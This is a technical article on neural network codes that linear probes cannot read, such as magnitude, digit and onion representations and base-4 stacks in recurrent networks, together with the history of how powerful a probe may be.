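# Onion, magnitude-coded and other neural representations that linear readout cannot recover

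## What a linear readout is and how information can escape it

A linear readout uses a weighted sum of a neural network's internal activations to recover a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is French or a statement is false. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the total is above a threshold, the readout classifies the input as having the property, and otherwise as lacking it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute, rely heavily on linear readouts because they take little compute, are easy to check, and work for a wide range of properties.

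A network can represent a property exactly, but in a form that no weighted sum of its activations recovers. Small recurrent networks store whole sequences this way, and a single number can encode several values in its digits. This matters for safety researchers, who train linear readouts to check what a model represents. A readout's failure to recover a property is weak evidence that the property is absent if the model could be storing it in another form.

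### Hidden states, directions and probes

A network's activations are the numbers that its individual units output. The activations at one layer, or at one time step in a network that reads its input step by step, form a vector called the hidden state. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has one hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Each layer adds its output to the running total it receives from the layer before (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

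A hidden state h can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per activation. A direction in that space is a list of weights w, and the projection of h on w is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. If w has length 1, the projection measures how far along the direction the point lies. A linear readout compares this projection with a threshold, which divides the space along a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more). For a property with many possible values, the readout computes one weighted sum per value and picks the value with the largest sum.

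A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's hidden states while the network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe is a linear readout. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. Researchers usually take a high score from the linear probe as evidence of a linear encoding, and a much higher score from the nonlinear probe than from the linear one as evidence of a nonlinear encoding, as in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe with unlimited flexibility may succeed through its own computation, however the network represents the property.

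Researchers often score a probe by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, chance gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking has an AUC of 0. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not require a threshold.

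Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them, with nonnegative coefficients. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many coefficients active at once. In the standard design, a latent's coefficient is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, with negative results set to zero. A linear readout therefore determines whether a latent is active, so latents share the limits of linear readouts.

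### Four points on a line

Suppose a network's hidden states, projected onto one direction, take only four values, all equally often. Inputs with a certain feature have values −1 and +1, and inputs without it have values −3 and +3. The distance from zero determines whether an input has the feature.

The AUC of the projection is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher value. The positives at −1 and +1 are both above the negative at −3 and below the one at +3. The positive is therefore higher in two of the four pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as expected from random scores. Reversing the sign of the projection reverses every comparison and leaves the AUC at 0.5.

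A threshold does better than that. The rule "present if the projection exceeds −2" is right about −3, −1 and +1 and wrong only about +3, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. No single threshold classifies all four points correctly, because the points with the feature lie between the points without it. Squaring the projection separates the two groups, giving 9 for both points without the feature and 1 for both points with it. Ranking the inputs by closeness to zero (that is, by minus the square) therefore gives an AUC of 1.

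The fitting method also matters. Linear probes commonly minimise logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. On these four points, any nonzero weight increases the total loss, so the best logistic probe has weight zero and gives every input the same score. Its accuracy is at chance, and its AUC is again 0.5, this time because every pair is tied.

A single noiseless code can give an accuracy of 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on what the researcher fits and how. The 75 per cent result is arguably the most misleading, because it looks like a feature that lies along a direction with some noise. The obvious response would be to gather more data, which would not help. AUC avoids that particular mistake, but it detects only a tendency for the feature to become more likely as the score rises. An AUC of 0.5 rules out only a trend in that score. Plotting the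 projections of the two classes side by side would quickly resolve this case.

He et al. show exactly how the signal disappears by splitting AUC into a weighted average over pairs of subgroups. If we split the four points by sign, the projection ranks the negative numbers perfectly (−1 above −3, AUC 1) and the positive numbers exactly backwards (+1 below +3, AUC 0). Of the two comparisons across the groups, one is right and one is wrong.

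Measurements like this are common outside neural networks. Both low and high haemoglobin in pregnancy can cause low birth weight, so a normal range needs two cutoffs. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range* addresses this problem. In *Arrow plot*, Silva-Fortes, Amaral Turkman and Sousa (2012) studied the same problem in genetics, where a disease may have one subtype with high activity of a gene and another with low activity. They compared 14 samples of normal B cells with 20 lymphomas, computing both the AUC and the overlap between the two distributions for each gene. Of 4,026 genes, 20 had an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6, an overlap below one half, and more than one peak in at least one group. One entry, a clone of the gene BCL7A, had an AUC of 0.477 and an overlap of 0.389. A search for AUC values near 0 or 1 would have missed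 all 20 genes, though chance may explain some of them, since there were only 34 samples and the selection cutoffs were arbitrary.

### A disc inside a ring

The same thing happens in two dimensions when the inputs with the feature lie in a disc of radius 1 and the inputs without it lie on a ring of radius 2 around the same centre. Rotating the plane by half a turn leaves both classes unchanged but reverses the order of their projections onto any direction, so the AUC is 0.5 along every direction in the plane. The squared length h₁² + h₂², however, separates the classes perfectly.

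A line that just touches the disc classifies the whole disc and a third of the ring correctly, or about two-thirds of all cases if the classes are equally common. This advantage over chance shrinks in higher dimensions. With two concentric shells of radii 1 and 2 in a space of several hundred dimensions, almost every point has a small projection on any given direction, and the best flat cut gets only about 58 per cent right. A linear readout of a realistic hidden state can therefore perform close to chance even when the state encodes the class perfectly.

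In both the line and the plane, the points with the feature have the same mean as the points without it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the class means are equal. One direction of the proof follows from convexity, because replacing every point with the mean of its class never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the means are equal, every point becomes the same point, where the predictor outputs a constant, so it can't have beaten a constant guess. The result covers logistic loss and squared error, which are convex, but not a count of mistakes, which is why a threshold could still get three points out of four.

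A projection can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal, as He and colleagues note. For example, suppose the positives are at −1, −1 and +2 and all the negatives are at 0. Both means are 0, but the AUC is 1/3, or 2/3 with the sign reversed. The symmetry of the disc and ring, rather than their equal means, keeps their AUC at 0.5.

The exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present, also meets the condition. If each feature has its own axis, with +1 for present and −1 for absent, the cases with exactly one feature occupy two opposite corners of a square and the remaining cases occupy the other two, so both groups have their mean at the centre. The product of the two coordinates is −1 when exactly one feature is present and +1 otherwise, but no weighted sum of the coordinates separates the two groups. A linear readout can still recover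 each feature perfectly on its own, so whether it works depends on what it is meant to recover from the hidden state. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it names the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset.

### Kinds of code

A linear readout fails, wholly or in part, to recover the information in each of the codes below. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found the onion representation in small recurrent networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

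| Code | What carries the meaning | What recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm code | The length of the whole activation vector | The sum of the squared activations |
| Magnitude code | Distance from zero along a direction, apart from the sign | The square or absolute value of the projection |
| Onion representation | The scale of each token's vector within a sum, which marks its position | Identifying the largest vector, subtracting it, and repeating |
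| Digit code | Several values at different scales of one number | Reading off the largest part, subtracting it, and rescaling |
| Exclusive-or of two features | Whether the two features differ | The product of two projections |

A norm code is the easiest of these to test for. Researchers train one linear probe on the raw hidden states, another on the same states rescaled to length 1, and a third on the length alone. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), rescaling barely reduced accuracy on any concept in Llama, Qwen or Gemma models, and probes on length alone stayed near chance. This held even in Gemma, where lengths vary a great deal. But linear probes already worked well on these concepts, so a norm code was unlikely for them.

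The digit code shows that a feature can be added to a hidden state linearly and still not be recoverable by a linear readout. Suppose feature A adds 1 to a number when it is present and feature B adds 2, so the number is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A threshold at 1.5 detects B, but no threshold detects A, which is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2. Yet both features were added in the same way, as a fixed amount along a fixed direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Linear accessibility means that, for every feature, some weighted sum of the hidden state's entries recovers the feature's value to within a small error.

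Garg and colleagues prove that a network needs more dimensions to store features if they must be linearly decodable. Suppose a network stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If the decoding must be linear, the network needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k). Doubling k then nearly quadruples the number of dimensions required for linear decoding, but only about doubles it for nonlinear decoding. Linear decoding needs more dimensions because the weighted sum for one feature also picks up a little of each other active feature, and this interference can add up. A shortage of dimensions is therefore one reason to look for nonlinear codes.

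### Why a circle does not belong in the table

A circle is a different case from the ring, though the two look alike. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. No single direction captures that arrangement, so the feature needs two dimensions.

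Weighted sums can still recover the day from the circle. If day k lies at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1, with coordinates x and y, the sum x·cos(2πk/7) + y·sin(2πk/7) equals 1 for day k, about 0.62 for the days on either side, and less for the rest. The largest of the seven sums identifies the day, and a threshold of 0.8 on any one of them picks out that day alone. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. The circles are nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

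Chris Olah made a similar distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He defines a representation as linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes its intensity, regardless of how many dimensions the feature has. Under this definition, each point on the circle marks a ray, and moving outward along the ray for Tuesday represents Tuesday more strongly. The codes in the table that depend on scale don't meet this definition. In the four-point example, multiplying the point at +1 by three moves it to +3, where the feature is absent. In an onion representation, rescaling a token's vector moves the token to another place in the sequence.

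A linear readout cannot separate every group of points on a circle from the rest. If the days of the week are arranged in order around the circle, a straight line can separate neighbouring days such as Saturday and Sunday from the others, but it cannot separate Monday and Wednesday from the other five.

### Present, readable, used

Information about a property is present in a hidden state if some function of the state, however complicated, predicts the property better than chance. A linear readout can find the information if a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to make that prediction. The network uses the information if its output depends on it. A linear probe that succeeds on fresh data shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A network can also use information that no linear probe can find, because its own layers are nonlinear. For example, a common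 type of unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of two such units, one fed x and the other −x, add up to the absolute value of x, which is enough to decode the four points.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change a hidden state partway through a computation and observe the output. One such intervention, amnesic probing, deletes the information that a probe has identified. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts earlier work with this method, which found that a high probe score does not necessarily come with a large effect on behaviour. Linear deletion can also miss nonlinear codes. The eraser in *LEACE* removes only directions along which the hidden state and the property vary together. The four points have no such direction, so the eraser changes nothing and the output stays the same. A researcher could easily conclude that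 the network ignores a feature it depends on.

Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from the other. If the researcher uses a hypothesised algorithm to predict the new output in advance, the patch is an interchange intervention.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares linear probes with patching, which copies hidden states from one input into another. The model was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, trained to count up to ten black shapes. In the middle layers, copying the state of one shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count only weakly there. In the final layers, linear probes read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the patches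 that contained shapes, but swapping those hidden states no longer changed the answer.

Either a nonlinear code for the count or a rough linear trace of it would produce this combination of weak linear probes and effective patches, and linear probes alone are not enough to distinguish them. Huang and Chang favour the rough trace. One of their results supports this interpretation, since patches from a four-shape image raised the answer for a one-shape image to 2 or 3, but never to 4.

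## Packing several values into one number, 1991 to 2022

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates the same fixed set of units at every step. The input can be any length, so a network that has to remember all of it must store more and more in each activation. In the early 1990s theorists worked out how to store a stack this way. A stack is a list that gives access only to its top item. A push adds an item on top, and a pop removes the top item. Programs use stacks to match brackets, because the bracket that opened last must close first.

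### A stack in base 4

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store a whole stack of bits as one number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0, the digit 3 stands for the bit 1, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. An empty stack is q = 0. The network's units compute weighted sums and pass them through a function σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, turns anything lower into 0 and turns anything higher into 1. That is enough for every stack operation:

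- Push the bit b: replace q with q/4 + b/2 + 1/4.
- Read the top bit: compute σ(4q − 2).
- Pop the top bit b: replace q with 4q − 2b − 1.
- Check that the stack is not empty: compute σ(4q), which is 1 if it holds anything and 0 if not.

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for the new one. Multiplying by 4 moves them back. Here is what happens when the network pushes 1, 0 and 1 and then pops all three:

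| Operation | Calculation | q | q in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Push 1 | 0.4375/4 + 3/4 | 0.859375 | 0.313 |
| Read 1, pop it | 4 × 0.859375 − 3 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Read 0, pop it | 4 × 0.4375 − 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Read 1, pop it | 4 × 0.75 − 3 | 0 | 0 |

In base 4, with only the digits 1 and 3, q is below 1/2 when the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1. The function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4, so it returns the top bit. In ordinary binary, the top bit would be harder to read, because numbers such as 0.1000 and 0.0111 have different top bits but nearly the same value, and such pairs get closer as the stack grows.

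A linear readout of q therefore recovers the top bit perfectly but the lower bits poorly. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best threshold on q recovers the kth bit from the top correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/2ᵏ, and the AUC has the same value. This probability is 75 per cent for the second bit, 62.5 per cent for the third, and 50.1 per cent for the tenth. The network stores every bit and reaches the deeper ones by popping those above them, but a researcher who probed it this way would probably conclude that it stores only the latest symbol and a fading trace of a few before it.

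The network must also control when it pops the stack. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that sums are enough for this, using the update σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c), where c is a control signal. When c is 1, the first term is the popped stack and the second is zero. When c is 0, the first term is zero and the second is q, so the stack is unchanged. The more obvious method is to multiply the stack operation by c, and Jordan Pollack, who had designed an earlier universal network, had conjectured that such products were necessary.

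Two such stacks can hold the tape of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer with unlimited memory. One stack stores what lies to the left of the machine's current position, and the other stores what lies to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag used this construction to prove that a network of 1,058 units can compute anything a computer can. The number of units is fixed, so the unlimited memory must come from unlimited precision in the activations.

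Real activations have limited precision. Each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a standard 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant binary digits, can hold a stack of 12 bits. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has 8 significant digits and can hold four. Noise also limits the stack's depth, because every pop multiplies any existing error in q by 4. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, and an error above 0.125 can push q across a threshold midway between the two ranges. The fifth bit is then unreliable even if the hardware keeps more digits.

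### What trained networks learned

These formulas show only what weights can do. Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, also looked at what training finds. He first described a bracket checker that keeps a single number z, starting at 1. An opening bracket halves z and a closing bracket doubles it, so z passes through 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the string "(())". The checker accepts if z ends above 0.75. An unmatched closing bracket would take z to 2, but the checker resets it to 0, where it stays.

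Pollack then trained networks with three recurrent units and 32 weights to classify strings of 0s and 1s according to seven rules, using short lists of accepted and rejected strings. He ran each rule ten times. All ten runs separated the training strings for "only 1s" and for "no three 0s in a row", five did for "0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s", and none did for a rule that required counting modulo three. He had hoped the hidden states would form a few clusters, one for each state of a small machine, and in some networks they did. But in the network for the four-block rule, which a machine with five states can check, the number of distinct states kept growing as he looked at finer scales. He measured the dimension of the set as 1.4 and took this as good evidence of a fractal, a set whose parts resemble the whole at ever smaller scales.

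The fine structure shows that different histories left different hidden states, but not that the network needed the difference. A rule with five states can't have required much of it. Wiles and Elman (1995) point out in *Learning to count without a counter* that recurrent networks often keep, for no apparent reason, information about the path they took.

Wiles and Elman chose a task that does require memory. Their strings had some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the network had to predict the next symbol, so it needed to track how many a's it had read to predict where the b's would end. They trained 20 networks with two hidden units each on strings with up to 11 a's. After two million training inputs, four networks handled strings with up to 12 a's and one went as far as 18. After three million, none got past 11. The networks that had generalised lost their solution,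 and many went back to predicting the symbol they had just read.

In the best network, one unit counted the a's by jumping back and forth around a fixed point, a value that the update leaves unchanged, and coming closer to it with each a. Wiles and Elman had expected an activation that rises by a step for each a. When the b's began, the other unit jumped back and forth while moving outward, and it reached the edge after the right number of steps. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They got the same mechanism to work for 85 a's by adjusting the recurrent weights slightly by hand.

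This is close to a magnitude code. In a simplified version where the distance halves each time, the positions relative to the fixed point are −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, 1/16 and so on. The distance from zero gives the count, and the sign shows only whether it is odd or even. As with the four points on a line, no single threshold separates "more than three" from "three or fewer". Wiles and Elman note that the current count cannot be read from the state, although during the b's one can tell how many more are due.

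Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman explained in 1999 why this method works. According to Tabor's *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks* (2000), they replaced the network with a linear approximation and found a saddle point, which attracts the state along one axis and repels it along another. The a's shrink the distance along the first axis, and the b's stretch it along the second. Rodriguez's *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (2001) extended the result to networks that also copy and store their counts.

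A network can avoid shrinking distances if its activations can grow. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared recurrent designs under fixed precision. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, updates its memory cell c by c ← f·c + i·g, where f and i lie between 0 and 1 and g lies between −1 and 1. With f and i near 1, the cell adds about 1 for each a and subtracts about 1 for each b. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so its state stays in that range. Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs, and simple recurrent networks whose units have no upper limit, can count in a way that GRUs and simple networks with bounded units cannot, and that their trained LSTMs used this mechanism.

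A count that grows by 1 is also easy to probe, since a threshold at 3.5 picks out every count above three. But the researcher has to probe the memory cell rather than the LSTM's output. The output depends on the tanh of the cell, which in 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1 for all counts from about ten upward.

### From counting to remembering order

After n symbols, a counter has about n possible values, whereas a stack of n bits has 2ⁿ possible contents. In 2000, Tabor showed how to build a network by hand for any context-free language, meaning any language that a machine with a single stack can recognise. His example with three stack symbols assigns each symbol to a corner of a triangle, and pushing a symbol moves the state halfway towards its corner. Each corner has its own part of the triangle, and the part containing the state identifies the symbol on top of the stack. Straight lines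 are enough to separate these parts. Adding dimensions makes room for more symbols, but Tabor notes that in any bounded space the required precision still grows exponentially with the depth of the stack.

In *Learning Exponential State-Growth Languages by Hill Climbing* (2003), Tabor trained networks to learn such codes. Each network had two linear hidden units that stored the stack and three units that responded to how close the state was to a learned centre. Tabor tried small changes to one weight at a time and kept whichever reduced the error most. On one stack language, 9 of 15 networks learned the training set perfectly, and on another, 11 of 15 did. These networks also made very few mistakes on sentences longer than any in training.

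Tabor plotted the states that a typical network visited as it pushed symbols. After 1,000 training steps, the states that should predict different next symbols overlapped. By 10,000 steps, they had formed a bounded fractal whose branches were moving apart. The branches no longer touched when training ended at about 51,000 steps. The remaining errors occurred because the learned pops did not exactly undo the learned pushes.

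Tabor's results show that training can find a stack stored at nested scales, though the design of his networks helped considerably. Their linear units allowed a pop to invert a push exactly, and he fixed the width of the readout units in advance.

### The digit code of 2022

Nearly twenty years later the same idea came up as a possible problem for interpretability. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that networks mostly store features as directions, and asked in an appendix what the alternative might look like. Their example packs two numbers x and y, both at least 0 and below 1, into a single number t:

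t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Z is a whole number, and ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. The formula rounds x down to a grid with spacing 1/Z and stores y in the gap before the next grid point. For example, if Z = 5, x = 0.67 and y = 0.25, then Zx = 3.35, which rounds down to 3, and t = (3 + 0.25)/5 = 0.65. Multiplying t by 5 during decoding gives 3.25. The whole part, 3, puts x between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best guess for x is 0.7. The fractional part, 0.25, is exactly y.

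If x and y are independent and uniform, a linear code that stores one and substitutes the average for the other has a total mean squared error of 1/12. With Z = 3 and perfect rounding, the digit code has an error of 1/108, one-ninth as large. A network's functions have no jumps, so it can only approximate rounding with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that the digit code still did better than the linear one with slopes as wide as 0.1.

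A linear probe can easily recover x but can barely detect y. With Z = 5, the cases where y is above one half occupy five separate intervals of the number line, with the other cases in between. The probe's AUC for telling the two groups apart is 0.6, and it falls towards 0.5 as Z grows.

Elhage and colleagues nevertheless expected networks to pack several values into one number only rarely, and gave three reasons. First, most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack the values before using them, and packing would be useful only for saving space across many layers. Second, packing and unpacking would take too many neurons. Third, gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps, would struggle to put steep slopes in the right places and to learn a matching encoder and decoder.

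The scheme needs fewer neurons than Elhage and colleagues estimate, which weakens their argument against it. They estimate 12 neurons for each grid step, or 36 for Z = 3, by assuming that every straight segment of a function takes two neurons. One neuron for each change of slope is enough, and the two functions that recover x and y can share neurons because they bend at the same points. That brings the total to about ten. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that one dimension and two always-active values is an unusually bad case for linear codes. When features are rarely active, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which they call superposition. They suspect that superposition is the better option in large models, but describe this as intuition.

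Noise may be the best reason, though it is not on their list. Decoding multiplies any error in t by Z, so with Z = 5 an error of 0.1 in t becomes an error of 0.5 in y, which makes y almost useless. Near a grid point, much smaller errors matter, since a t of 0.599 decodes to a y of 0.995 and a t of 0.601 decodes to a y of 0.005. Interference between features in superposition introduces this kind of error. A network could protect t by making it larger, but then t would interfere more with everything else.

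The recurrent networks of the 1990s and Tabor's later ones support the prediction that codes at shrinking scales are hard to learn, but they rule out any stronger claim, because training did find such codes. It found them in a minority of Wiles and Elman's runs and then lost them. Tabor's networks failed as the 2022 argument predicts, with pops that did not match their pushes. However, these networks had only two or three units for storage, so they had little choice but to use such codes, whereas large transformers have thousands of dimensions at each token.

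Recurrent networks also use the same weights at every step, so one decoder can unpack a stack of any depth, one item at a time. A transformer would need additional layers for each item it unpacked while processing a single token. Small recurrent networks are the most likely place to find nested codes, and in 2024 Csordás and colleagues found the onion representation in such networks trained with ordinary gradient descent.

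Elhage and colleagues did not think a digit code would defeat interpretability, even if it were common. Researchers could treat t as an ordinary direction and work out the packing and unpacking as they would any other part of the network. This would fail if a network did complicated computations on the packed values without ever unpacking them, which Elhage and colleagues thought unlikely.

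## How powerful a probe may be: the argument of 2016 to 2022

A linear probe on Siegelmann and Sontag's stack would find the top bit and little below it, whereas a strong enough nonlinear probe would find every bit. But a strong probe can work out answers that the network never computes. For example, if a hidden state holds two features on separate axes, a probe with a few hidden units can learn whether they differ, even if the network never compares them. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers proposed several ways to balance the risk of missing what a network encodes against the risk of crediting it with the probe's own computation, mostly while testing what language models represent about grammar.

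### Why linear probes became standard

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these probes to thermometers. The last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable in that layer's input. A linear probe measures how separable they are at each layer. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the result does not depend on where the optimization starts.

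In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block, rising only once in between. The later layers cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do, because the network computes them from the pixels, but they hold that information in a form the probes can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the photograph.

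This argument is strongest for the last layer. Alain and Bengio themselves say that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product of training. If a network pops a stack one item at a time, training does not require the lower items to be linearly readable before the network uses them.

Researchers also came to prefer linear probes because these probes can do little computation of their own. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) still gives this reason, and reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions earlier studies with the same pattern. This pattern supports using linear probes to compare layers or models, but it does not help with a property that a linear probe misses everywhere.

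### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without relying on linguistic structure. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

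| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags is therefore poor evidence of a nonlinear code, since memorisation could easily account for it. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

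Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

That explanation implies that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

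Nonlinear codes pose a further difficulty because selectivity detects memorisation, but a probe can compute an answer without memorising anything. A probe with a few hidden units can compute whether two features differ, but could not store random tags for thousands of words. It would therefore look selective even though the network itself may never make that comparison.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning make an activation patch succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat the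 control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Why information alone is too weak a standard

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, which is to use the most accurate probe available. They defined the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

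I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average logarithmic loss, in bits, is never below H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, memorisation is not a flaw in a probe, and a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

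The same paper shows that, under this definition, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does if no two sentences produce the same hidden states. This holds whatever the network has learned. Processing a sentence S cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). When no two sentences share hidden states, the network is invertible, meaning that some function recovers S from R. Recovering S is also processing, so I(T; S) is at most I(T; R), and the two must be equal.

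This holds for any layer, taken as a whole, that gives different sentences different hidden states, even in an untrained network. It also applies to properties other than grammar. A deterministic network's final answer depends only on its input, so its first layer already contains all the information about whether that answer will be wrong. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, looking for syntax in hidden states is "nonsensical".

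The papers in this argument assumed that different inputs produce different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models. With random initial weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final hidden state. In about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, they found no two with the same hidden state.

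Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's hidden states without an error. Their algorithm runs the network on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose hidden state matches, so the decoder effectively contains a copy of the whole network. They conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. This is right for any property that the prompt determines, but it also means that the presence of information does not show whether a representation is useful.

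Real probes do not reach the theoretical limit. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's hidden states identify the word, so in theory they must carry at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet the estimates of information about part of speech were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, even though they picked the best of 50 probes each time. The estimates evidently depended on how easily a probe could learn from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues ended by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but did not attempt one.

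### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for each representation form a curve of accuracy against complexity, and a better representation has a higher curve. The paper measured the complexity of linear probes by the size of the weight matrix, and that of nonlinear probes by how well they could memorise shuffled labels.

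The curves gave an odd result on part-of-speech labelling, a simple task. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes of every complexity did better with vectors that give each word its own axis and ignore context than with BERT's representations. This was largely because of the task, since giving each word its usual tag is enough to get 86 per cent right in English. When the probes had to recover the whole syntax tree of a sentence, they did much better with BERT. The paper leaves open which measure of complexity to use, and different measures can lead to different conclusions about the network.

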